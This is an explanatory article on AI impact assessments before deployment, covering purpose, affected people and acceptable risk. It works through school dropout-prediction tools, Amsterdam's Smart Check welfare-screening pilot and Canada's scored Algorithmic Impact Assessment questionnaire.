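# AI impact assessment before deployment: purpose, affected people and acceptable risk

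## What an AI impact assessment asks

An AI impact assessment is a documented inquiry into how an AI system will affect people, which an organisation carries out before putting the system to use and updates afterwards. Governments, companies and standards bodies have drawn up many versions since the late 2010s. These differ a good deal in length and legal force, but most cover three questions: what the system is for, whom it will affect and how, and whether the risk that remains after precautions is reasonable to accept.

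Each answer depends on the one before. An assessor who does not know which decisions a system will inform cannot list the people those decisions affect. Without that list, the assessor cannot say how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or whether the people harmed would get anything in return.

An imaginary school district wants a model to flag pupils who are likely to drop out. Each year 2,000 pupils enter its high schools, and 200 of them will not graduate on time. The district can afford to tutor 300. A software company offers a model that uses attendance, test results and disciplinary records to give each pupil a score. Such tools are common. By 2015, more than half of US public schools had some kind of early warning system, according to a federal survey cited in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023).

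### Purpose comes first

The district could state its purpose as "reduce dropout" or "rank pupils for limited tutoring". These sound similar, and the company could sell the same model for either.

If the purpose is to reduce dropout, the score may be used in almost any decision, including which families a counsellor calls, what a teacher reads about a new class and where the district sends money. The model can then affect all 2,000 pupils, and much of the danger comes from the label, because a teacher who sees "high risk" beside a child's name may expect less of that child. If the purpose is instead to rank pupils for tutoring, the score is used in one decision a year, and the pupils with the most at stake are those who need a tutor but are not among the 300 selected.

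*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of lost help a harm of allocation, in which a group goes without a resource or an opportunity. Stigma is closer to what the paper calls a harm of representation, in which a system reinforces the subordination of a social or cultural group. The paper asks public agencies to look for both, and notes that research on biased algorithms had mostly dealt with allocation.

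From 2012, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that scored pupils in grades 6 to 9 from 0 to 100 on their chance of graduating on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page gives the statewide threshold as 78.5. Pupils counted as high risk if their score was below the threshold even after adding the margin of error. Perdomo and colleagues found that about 70% of the high-risk group graduated on time, compared with nearly 97% of the low-risk group and about 90% of pupils statewide. They concluded that the system sorted pupils accurately. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes the system more harshly, as wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time.

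It makes sense to look for pupils to tutor in a group where 30% fail to graduate on time, about three times the state's rate. But a teacher who takes the label to mean that a particular child won't graduate on time will usually be wrong, since 70% of the group do.

The findings on race are split in a similar way. The Markup found that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils, and pupils told its reporters that the label was stigmatising. Perdomo and colleagues found the scores more accurate for non-White pupils, but warned that schools relying on them might put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who were equally at risk. So the concern is too many false alarms for Black and Hispanic pupils if the label brings stigma, and ranking them too low if it brings tutoring. An assessor cannot weigh these harms until the district has decided what the score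 is for.

A tool's purpose can also change over time. The Wisconsin department described its score as a starting point for inquiry into a pupil's case. The Markup reported that middle schools in Racine used it to select pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. An assessment of the score as a tool for offering help would not have covered this use.

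### People who never touch the system

The people who use the district's model are counsellors and administrators. The pupils never log in, and in Wisconsin those whom The Markup interviewed were surprised to learn that the system existed. Affected people are all those on whom a system has effects, users or not. The final draft of an international standard on the subject, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in January 2025, has a still wider category, the "interested party". It takes in anyone who can affect a decision, anyone whom the decision can affect, and anyone who merely believes it does. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, IEC the International Electrotechnical Commission.)

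In the imaginary district, the list would include parents, teachers whose classes change, and pupils who had a tutor last year but lose the place to someone with a worse score. The list grows again if funding depends on the score, as it does in Nevada. Infinite Campus, a company that sells pupil-record software, calculates a "grad score" between 50 and 150 for each pupil. Education Week (2024) reported that districts in several states use it to pick out individual pupils for attention, while Nevada gives districts an extra 35 cents on each dollar of base funding for every pupil in the medium-risk and high-risk bands.

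Nevada previously identified "at-risk" pupils by family income. *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, an article by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, puts the number who qualified on that measure at 271,618. After the definition changed, the number fell to about 63,000, according to The Nevada Independent. A poor child whose grad score is too high to qualify may never hear of the algorithm, but the school no longer receives at-risk money for that child. School budget officers are also affected. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (2025), by the education research organisation WestEd, notes that scores change yearly, so the pupils who attract the funding can change too, which makes budgets harder to plan.

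Assessors can easily overlook people outside the transaction, and they did so before AI. Reisman and colleagues describe a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, where environmental assessors failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement.

### Putting the risk into words

The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, usually shares the work of assessment with the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Here the provider is the software company and the deployer is the district. Neither can do the assessment alone, because the provider knows how it built the model, while the deployer knows its pupils, its staff and what happens after a flag appears. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that buyers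 often cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures, because the vendor developed the model for a different population or setting. They cite a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, which outside researchers found missed 67% of patients with the condition while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

Suppose the district tests the model on its own past records. Of the 300 pupils with the worst scores, 90 did not graduate on time and 210 did, about the same proportion as in Wisconsin. The other 110 pupils who did not graduate on time were not among the 300.

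Likelihood is the probability of a given harm over a stated period and population, and it can vary greatly with the population chosen. About 10% of pupils entering high school (210 in 2,000) are falsely labeled "high risk", but among pupils on the list, the share is 70%. Of the pupils who will miss graduation, 55% (110 in 200) are passed over. All three figures are correct, so a district that wanted to look good could publish only the first.

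The severity of a harm depends on its gravity, how many people it affects and how far it can be undone. The district can make up a missed term of tutoring the following term. A pupil's failure to earn a diploma is much harder to remedy, and once a label has changed how a teacher sees a child, the effect may be impossible to undo.

Mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. The district might show scores only to counsellors and delete them each summer. It might also pay for 50 more places for pupils whom teachers refer. If those referrals reach 30 of the 110 pupils the model missed, 80 will still be missed. The residual risk is the harm to those 80 pupils and any stigma that remains despite the limits on access.

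Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the district would do without the model. Suppose it could give the same 350 places to its weakest schools, without using scores, and also miss 80 pupils. The model would then add labels and expense without helping more pupils, and the risk would be unreasonable however small. If the simpler scheme missed 130, the district would have to weigh tutoring 50 pupils who would otherwise be missed against the harm that labels do to the rest.

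### The option of not building it

An assessment has to include "do not build it" as an option from the start. Reisman and colleagues wrote that assessment should help communities determine "where – or if" the use of a system is acceptable. Liu and colleagues discuss the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what an organisation would do without a predictive model. Often it would apply hand-written priority rules or leave the matter to staff. They add that more resources may serve a policy goal better than a new ranking of who gets the existing ones.

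In 2011, Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, The Markup reported. The governor cut the money from the budget, and the department began piloting its warning system the next year. An impact assessment could not have restored the money, but it could have recorded that the model was a substitute for direct funding.

The evidence on what the model achieved is weak. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a risk threshold, who should otherwise be much alike. They estimated that being placed in the higher-risk group raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from -2% to 12%, so there may be no effect. They also argued that Wisconsin could have chosen pupils just as well using only school and district data, such as size, budget and average income. Five schools accounted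 for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Wisconsin withdrew the dashboards in October 2023 and said it was evaluating the future of its early warning systems.

This result does not hold everywhere, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying it to cities like New York. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) compares it with a study of eviction prevention in which outreach to individuals did substantially better than outreach by neighbourhood. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) likewise found that individual targeting kept significant value even in a highly segregated city. Prediction can also help when someone acts on it. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The imaginary district would have to run the comparison on its own records. It should also include the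 loss of privacy, since critics have recommended allocation by school or neighbourhood on privacy grounds as well as for its results, as Jacobsen and Kohli note in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026).

### Where the practice comes from

AI impact assessments are modeled on environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to publish the result as an environmental impact statement. Reisman and colleagues credit the process with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values, but acknowledge that it has not solved environmental degradation. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) point to a more critical interpretation, that the process has mainly helped development projects go ahead.

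The data protection impact assessment is a closer relative. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people whose data it holds, and sets out its safeguards. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing begins. This assessment would address much of what the school district needs to examine. But the regulation does not oblige organisations to publish their assessments, and Reisman and colleagues objected that it gives outside researchers no built-in role in them.

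Reisman and colleagues' own proposal, which the AI Now Institute published in April 2018, aimed to fill that gap for public agencies. Before acquiring a system, an agency would publish its definition of an "automated decision system", disclose the system's purpose and reach, assess the likely effects on different communities, and plan how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. The public would then comment, and anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it before an oversight body or a court. The agency would renew the assessment on a regular schedule, for example every two years. These requirements would apply however the agency acquired the system. The data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made the platform less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues argue that the city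 might have rejected it outright if there had been an assessment beforehand.

Watkins and colleagues compared impact assessments in five fields (environment, privacy, data protection, human rights and public finance). They warned that an "impact", a proxy that an institution can record and act on, can diverge from the harm that people experience. It is easy to record on a form that the model missed 110 pupils, but much harder to record what a fourteen-year-old makes of the words "high risk".

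### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

Most of these models belong to one branch of law or one kind of organisation. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is a general standard for AI system impact assessment that organisations of any size or sector can apply if they develop, provide or use AI. It gives guidance on carrying out and documenting the assessment, includes a template, and connects the assessment to companion standards on AI governance, risk management and management systems.

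Two points in the January draft would have helped in Wisconsin. The first is reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the developer did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, such as a teacher looking up tutoring scores to decide who sits at the back. The second is a list of changes that should prompt a fresh assessment, including changes in the intended use, the data or the law. The organisation should reassess before it makes the change, so Racine's schools would have had to do so before using dropout scores to place pupils in a behaviour programme.

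The standard is weaker on the third question. The draft that ISO/IEC circulated lets each organisation define which systems are "high-risk" and so need a full assessment, and it lists the organisation's "risk appetite" among the factors that shape the process. Under the draft, organisations should give interested parties documentation of the process "where appropriate", which is much less than the public comment and legal challenge that Reisman and colleagues wanted.

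### Audits and conformity assessments

People often confuse impact assessment with auditing and conformity assessment. An audit tests a system against set criteria. Watkins and colleagues note that auditing is narrower and better developed than impact assessment, and that it examines how a system functions and whether its description is accurate. An auditor could tell the school district whether the model's error rates for Black and White pupils stay within a chosen limit. A conformity assessment tests a product against legal requirements, such as those the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems, and is largely the provider's concern.

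Both supply evidence that an impact assessment needs, but neither settles whether the district should rank its pupils at all, or whether the money would do more good if spent on extra tutors in its weakest schools. An auditor also needs a system to examine, whereas the district can begin an impact assessment while the model is still only an item in a budget proposal.

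## Amsterdam's welfare-screening algorithm

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had been using an algorithm to profile parents who received childcare benefits for fraud risk. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and pushed some families into debt and poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

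Amsterdam began designing its own screening algorithm, Smart Check, in 2019. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that officials had learned from past failures. One such failure was SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court in The Hague ruled against in February 2020. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. Another was Amsterdam's own "Fraud Scorecard", which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

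### Fewer investigations and lower costs

When a resident of Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can send anything suspicious to the city's investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or, in some cases, visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. According to Bodaar's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

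The city wanted Smart Check to take over the initial review from caseworkers. The overall goal was to conduct fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms that investigated the project. The model also had to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and perform better than caseworkers. In one document, the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since residents who receive money by mistake may have to pay it back.

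These aims can conflict. Applicants who have done nothing wrong benefit when the city investigates fewer people, but the city may save more money by investigating more people, provided it finds enough errors to cover the cost. Someone had to decide how suspicious an application must look before the model flagged it, and a statement of purpose that included both aims could not settle that threshold.

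### What the model learned from

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model calculated a risk score from the 15 inputs and marked any application above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy".

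The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns separately how each input raises or lowers the score, then adds up the effects. Staff can see which inputs led to a flag, an advantage over a model whose workings nobody can follow. But a caseworker may see that an applicant's housing history raised the score without knowing whether it should have.

The city trained the model on records of about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, whom the city consulted, warned that using old records also brings in past biases. If caseworkers had more often been wrong about one ethnic group, the model could learn to treat that group as more suspect. The city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation.

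The records also covered only people the city had already investigated. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the applications in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city would later run the model on every application, most of which caseworkers would not have found suspicious.

### The assessments and who approved

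The city built the model and planned to use it, so as both provider and deployer it was responsible for the whole assessment. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website of public-sector algorithms, lists a data protection impact assessment, an AI impact assessment, an information-security scan and a human rights assessment called IAMA. According to the entry, these identified the residual risks, which it does not describe. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

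IAMA is the Dutch abbreviation for Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms. Utrecht University developed the assessment in 2021 for the Ministry of the Interior. In 2022 the lower house of parliament passed a motion to make it mandatory. Utrecht University's *Dutch House of Representatives endorses mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms* discusses the vote with reference to the childcare benefits scandal. The version used in the Smart Check project, also available in English as the Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), has four parts, in which a team discusses why it wants the algorithm, what data and methods the algorithm uses, how staff will use the output, and how the algorithm will affect fundamental rights.

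The university published a second version in February 2026. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes it as simpler and as matching Article 27 of the EU AI Act, on fundamental rights impact assessments. The new version also sets out the weighing of rights step by step. Under *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), the team first judges how close the threatened right is to basic values such as autonomy and dignity, and how far the algorithm would restrict it. The team uses these judgments to rate the interference as serious, medium or light. It then considers whether the algorithm is almost certain to achieve its purpose, and whether other means would do so with less harm to rights.

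The rating determines how much proof the team needs. A serious interference is proportionate only if the algorithm is likely to be very effective and there is no real alternative, while a small improvement may justify a light interference. If the team cannot call the use reasonable, it must stop and rethink the plan. Otherwise it weighs all the interests and gives its advice, and a responsible politician or official decides whether to accept the residual risk. Gerards and colleagues concede that this weighing can never be wholly rational, because there is no objective way to compare privacy with, say, cost savings.

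People could disagree about how to rate Smart Check under this method. A flag led first to a check by an employee, but it could eventually lead to a home visit by an investigator. The privacy of the home is close to the core of the right to private life, so a team that considered the visit would demand much more evidence that the model worked than a team that considered only the flag.

Many teams struggle with the form. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated ten completed IAMAs for the interior ministry, all using the first version. Only 7 of its 57 questions were in the part on human rights, and 35% of the answers in that part were incomplete. Six of the ten assessments contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. Three did not make clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, and teams often described effects from the organisation's point of view instead of the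 citizen's. Organisations also told the evaluators that an IAMA can come too late for a meaningful discussion of "why", because the algorithm already exists. The sample is small and came from five organisations that volunteered, so IAMAs in general may well be worse. All five said that the exercise had started an ethical discussion, which may not be apparent from the completed forms.

### The Participation Council's objection

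Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that "everyone was against it".

In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Goelzer (2024) describes the council's reasons in *Slimme Check*, an article on the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam. Members thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. They objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small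 percentage of irregular applications. In their letter, they put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

In response, the city cut the number of variables and removed those that might introduce bias, including age, but it did not stop the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who later managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. But the argument based on the 3% figure can be checked with arithmetic.

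### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 3% of the applications, or 30, are fraudulent. Suppose a model catches 70% of the fraud and wrongly flags 20% of the honest applicants. The 3% comes from the Participation Council, and the other figures are invented for illustration. The model correctly flags 21 people and wrongly flags 194. Because honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by about 32 to 1, only about one flag in ten is right, even though the model may sound fairly accurate.

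Smart Check, however, was looking for applications with large errors, whatever the reason for them. Those are more common than fraud, since people forget to mention a savings account or misunderstand a question. With the same two accuracy figures, the result changes a good deal as errors become more common:

| Applications with an error, per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
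|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 194 | 10% |
| 100 | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| 200 | 140 | 160 | 47% |

A higher threshold would change the share of correct flags again. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications contain errors, and the city flags only the very highest scores, so that the model finds 40 of the 100 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 900. That gives 40 correct flags and 27 wrong ones, so about 60% are correct. This would be better than the caseworkers' record, but the model would miss 60 applications with errors.

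The 3% figure showed that the city needed to know how common large errors were among all applicants, which it could not learn from the records of past investigations. The figure could not show that a model of this kind must be wrong most of the time.

The arithmetic also leaves out the value of a correct flag. A flag counts as "correct" whether it finds deliberate fraud or an honest mistake, but a home visit is harder to justify for a mistake that a phone call could have cleared up. Dutch social security rules made this worse by counting every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud, as Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, noted in a 2024 letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). He said that Amsterdam would distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and mistakes. If the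 city had done this before building Smart Check, it could have weighed the benefits of catching each separately.

### Bias in the first model and among caseworkers

In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's letter, the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

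The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens than people who were. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The designers had left out nationality and gender, but other inputs can correlate with them.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. They erred in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The test gave the city a baseline for comparison, which an assessment of the model alone would lack. It also showed that keeping people in charge of the screening would not avoid bias.

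### Choosing a definition of fairness

Whether a model is biased can depend on how one counts. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
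| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show that non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes, as the last row shows.

Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row, which statisticians may call the false positive share. The city reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so each group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the measure in the last row, the false discovery rate, because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency and too little on the model's effect on vulnerable groups.

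No model could have satisfied everyone, because the groups differed in how often investigators had found something. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in this data counted as worth investigating. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and 60 of the non-Dutch and 50 of the Dutch applicants have made large errors. A model that finds half of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 12 people in each is fair by the city's definition. Yet among applicants who have made no large errors, it flags 30% of the non-Dutch (12 in 40) and 24% of the Dutch (12 in 50). Its flags are wrong in 29% of non-Dutch cases (12 in 42) and 32% of Dutch ones (12 in 37).

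An innocent non-Dutch applicant could reasonably call this model unfair. A flagged Dutch applicant could also complain, since a flag is weaker evidence against a Dutch person. No one can determine from statistics which complaint should count for more. The 60% and the 47% also depend on investigators' judgments. If investigators were too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, their past bias explains part of the difference between the groups and distorts every measure that relies on those judgments.

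### Reweighting the records

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. They tried reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others. Among applications labeled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for the remaining applications. This weakened the association in the training data between the investigation-worthy label and non-Western nationality, along with any input correlated with that nationality.

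In tests on the earlier applications, this nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal testing, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The city had not looked at parenthood in its own bias analysis.

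Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, wrote to officials that balancing the model for migrants as a whole would not make it fair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postal codes. He is right that equal averages can hide differences within a group. With enough subgroups, some will contain too few people for any test to detect a bias, so the city could never have ruled out bias completely.

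### The pilot

The entry in the Algorithm Register sets out the city's case for a trial with real applicants. The city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at identifying which applications deserved investigation. The city argued that the model was therefore proportionate, since greater accuracy would mean fewer needless investigations.

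The city's idea of proportionality was much narrower than the Participation Council's. The council had objected to profiling everyone who applies for welfare in order to find a few irregular applications. The city's argument was about how many people the model would wrongly flag, and it would hold only if the model remained accurate outside the tests.

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, or into August according to other accounts. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. When it flagged one, an enforcement employee first judged whether the case was worth investigating. If so, a colleague investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision. Staff had training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too readily. Unlike in the earlier tests, the investigations could have consequences for the applicants.

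The reweighted model flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, although it was meant to flag fewer. The chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction from the first model. The reweighted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and people with children than those without.

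The model may have flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training records were investigation-worthy, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. With that training data, a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The city's evaluation was more positive than the journalists'. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is better supported, because they published their code and data, including results by group, while the article on the research platform gives no figures. However, privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so they sent their tests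 to the city, which ran them and returned totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, the results did not match exactly.

The comparison with caseworkers is also in some doubt. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but the technical analysis says the model had fully replaced the old screening. If it had, the caseworkers' record came from an earlier period and different applications.

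The accounts of the model's bias may conflict less than they appear to. If, for example, half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 80 of them, a rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of the 800 women. That gap of 18 people could well arise by chance, so the city could have found a worrying difference and still been unable to tell whether the model was biased. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

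In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop. He argued that the model inevitably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. Groot Wassink ended the pilot later that month because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

### Whether the process worked

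One can read the Amsterdam case as a success. The city tested the model before using it on anyone, found a bias and tried to correct it. It ran a limited pilot with several layers of human review, and withdrew the model when the results were poor. It also gave the code to journalists who had exposed a similar system in Rotterdam. Smart Check's pilot lasted a few months, whereas the childcare benefits scandal went on for six years. An elected politician ended the pilot although the team wanted to continue.

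De Zwart considers it a failure. He told the reporters that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council had asked the city to stop the project 20 months before Groot Wassink stopped it. In the meantime, the city ran the model on real applicants. It later estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. City council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote, and wondered whether the resources could have been used differently, such as to hire more people to meet residents in person.

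The reason for the withdrawal at least partly supports de Zwart's reading. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not be certain that this model would not discriminate. That left open whether screening welfare applicants this way was disproportionate in itself. If the pilot had gone well, Smart Check would probably have continued despite that objection, without the city's political leaders having to answer it. Although the process tested the model well, it was a poor way to decide whether Amsterdam should use one.

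The critics did not know in March 2022 that the model would fail. Their prediction of bias turned out to be justified, but the reweighted version looked fair in tests, so the pilot did produce new information. The city could have decided without a pilot how much accuracy, if any, would justify the intrusion. If no result could have made the screening acceptable, there was no reason to expose 1,600 people to it.

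When the city stopped using Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the Participation Council had always said so. Its members had wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and its own distrust of people on welfare. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

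The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because, according to the explanatory note in Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The note does not mention Smart Check. Under the rules for the Participation Council's successor, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), clients or their organisations hold at least six of up to twelve seats.

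Bodaar has said the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times. In his 2024 letter, Groot Wassink also announced a pilot in which staff would make some checks at random, alongside those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects whom they investigate. Random checks on applications could also show what share of all applications contain errors, which the city did not know when it set Smart Check's threshold.

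## Canada's scored questionnaire for government systems

Canada's federal government assesses automated systems with a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whereas teams using the Dutch IAMA discuss an algorithm and write down their reasoning. A department must complete the questionnaire before it uses an automated system to make decisions about the public or to help staff make them. The score determines which safeguards the department must put in place.

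The requirement comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and became binding on new systems a year later. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government operations, is responsible for the directive. It covers more than AI, since an "automated decision system" is any technology that assists or replaces human judgment, including a set of hand-written rules. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest amendments date from 24 June 2025.

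### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page dated 28 May 2026. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
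| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The project questions include why the department wants to automate and what its clients would gain. The impact questions are about rights, dignity, health, economic interests, and how long the effects of a decision last. The data questions cover matters such as personal information and security classification.

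The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. Level I (up to 25%) means little or no impact, level II (26% to 50%) moderate impact, level III (51% to 75%) high impact and level IV (76% or more) very high impact.

Mitigation has a separate score of up to 77 points, with 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as audit trails, privacy protection and a way for people to challenge decisions. Only a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its raw score before looking up the level.

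Because the points are added together, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A system that received the maximum for both impact and decision, 60 points in all, and nothing elsewhere would score 36%, which is level II, "moderate impact". A real system would also receive some points for its data and design, but it would need about 26 of them to reach level III.

The secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but it has the opposite effect for risk questions. A department that does not know how long a decision's effects last will score lower than one that knows they are permanent.

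Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before the system goes into use. They publish the second version and must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### Duties at each level

The Government of Canada circulated a draft of the 2025 amendments as *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The table lists the main duties in that draft, which may differ in detail from the final text.

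| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also points to a published explanation | Same as level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons when the department denies a benefit or service | Same as level II | Same as level II |
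| Human decision | Not required, but staff can override the system | Same as level I | A human makes the final decision | Same as level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department, and an assistant deputy minister is one rank below. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no specific approval at levels I and II, and no notice at level I. From level II up, departments have to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how the system might affect different groups, for example by gender, age, disability or race.

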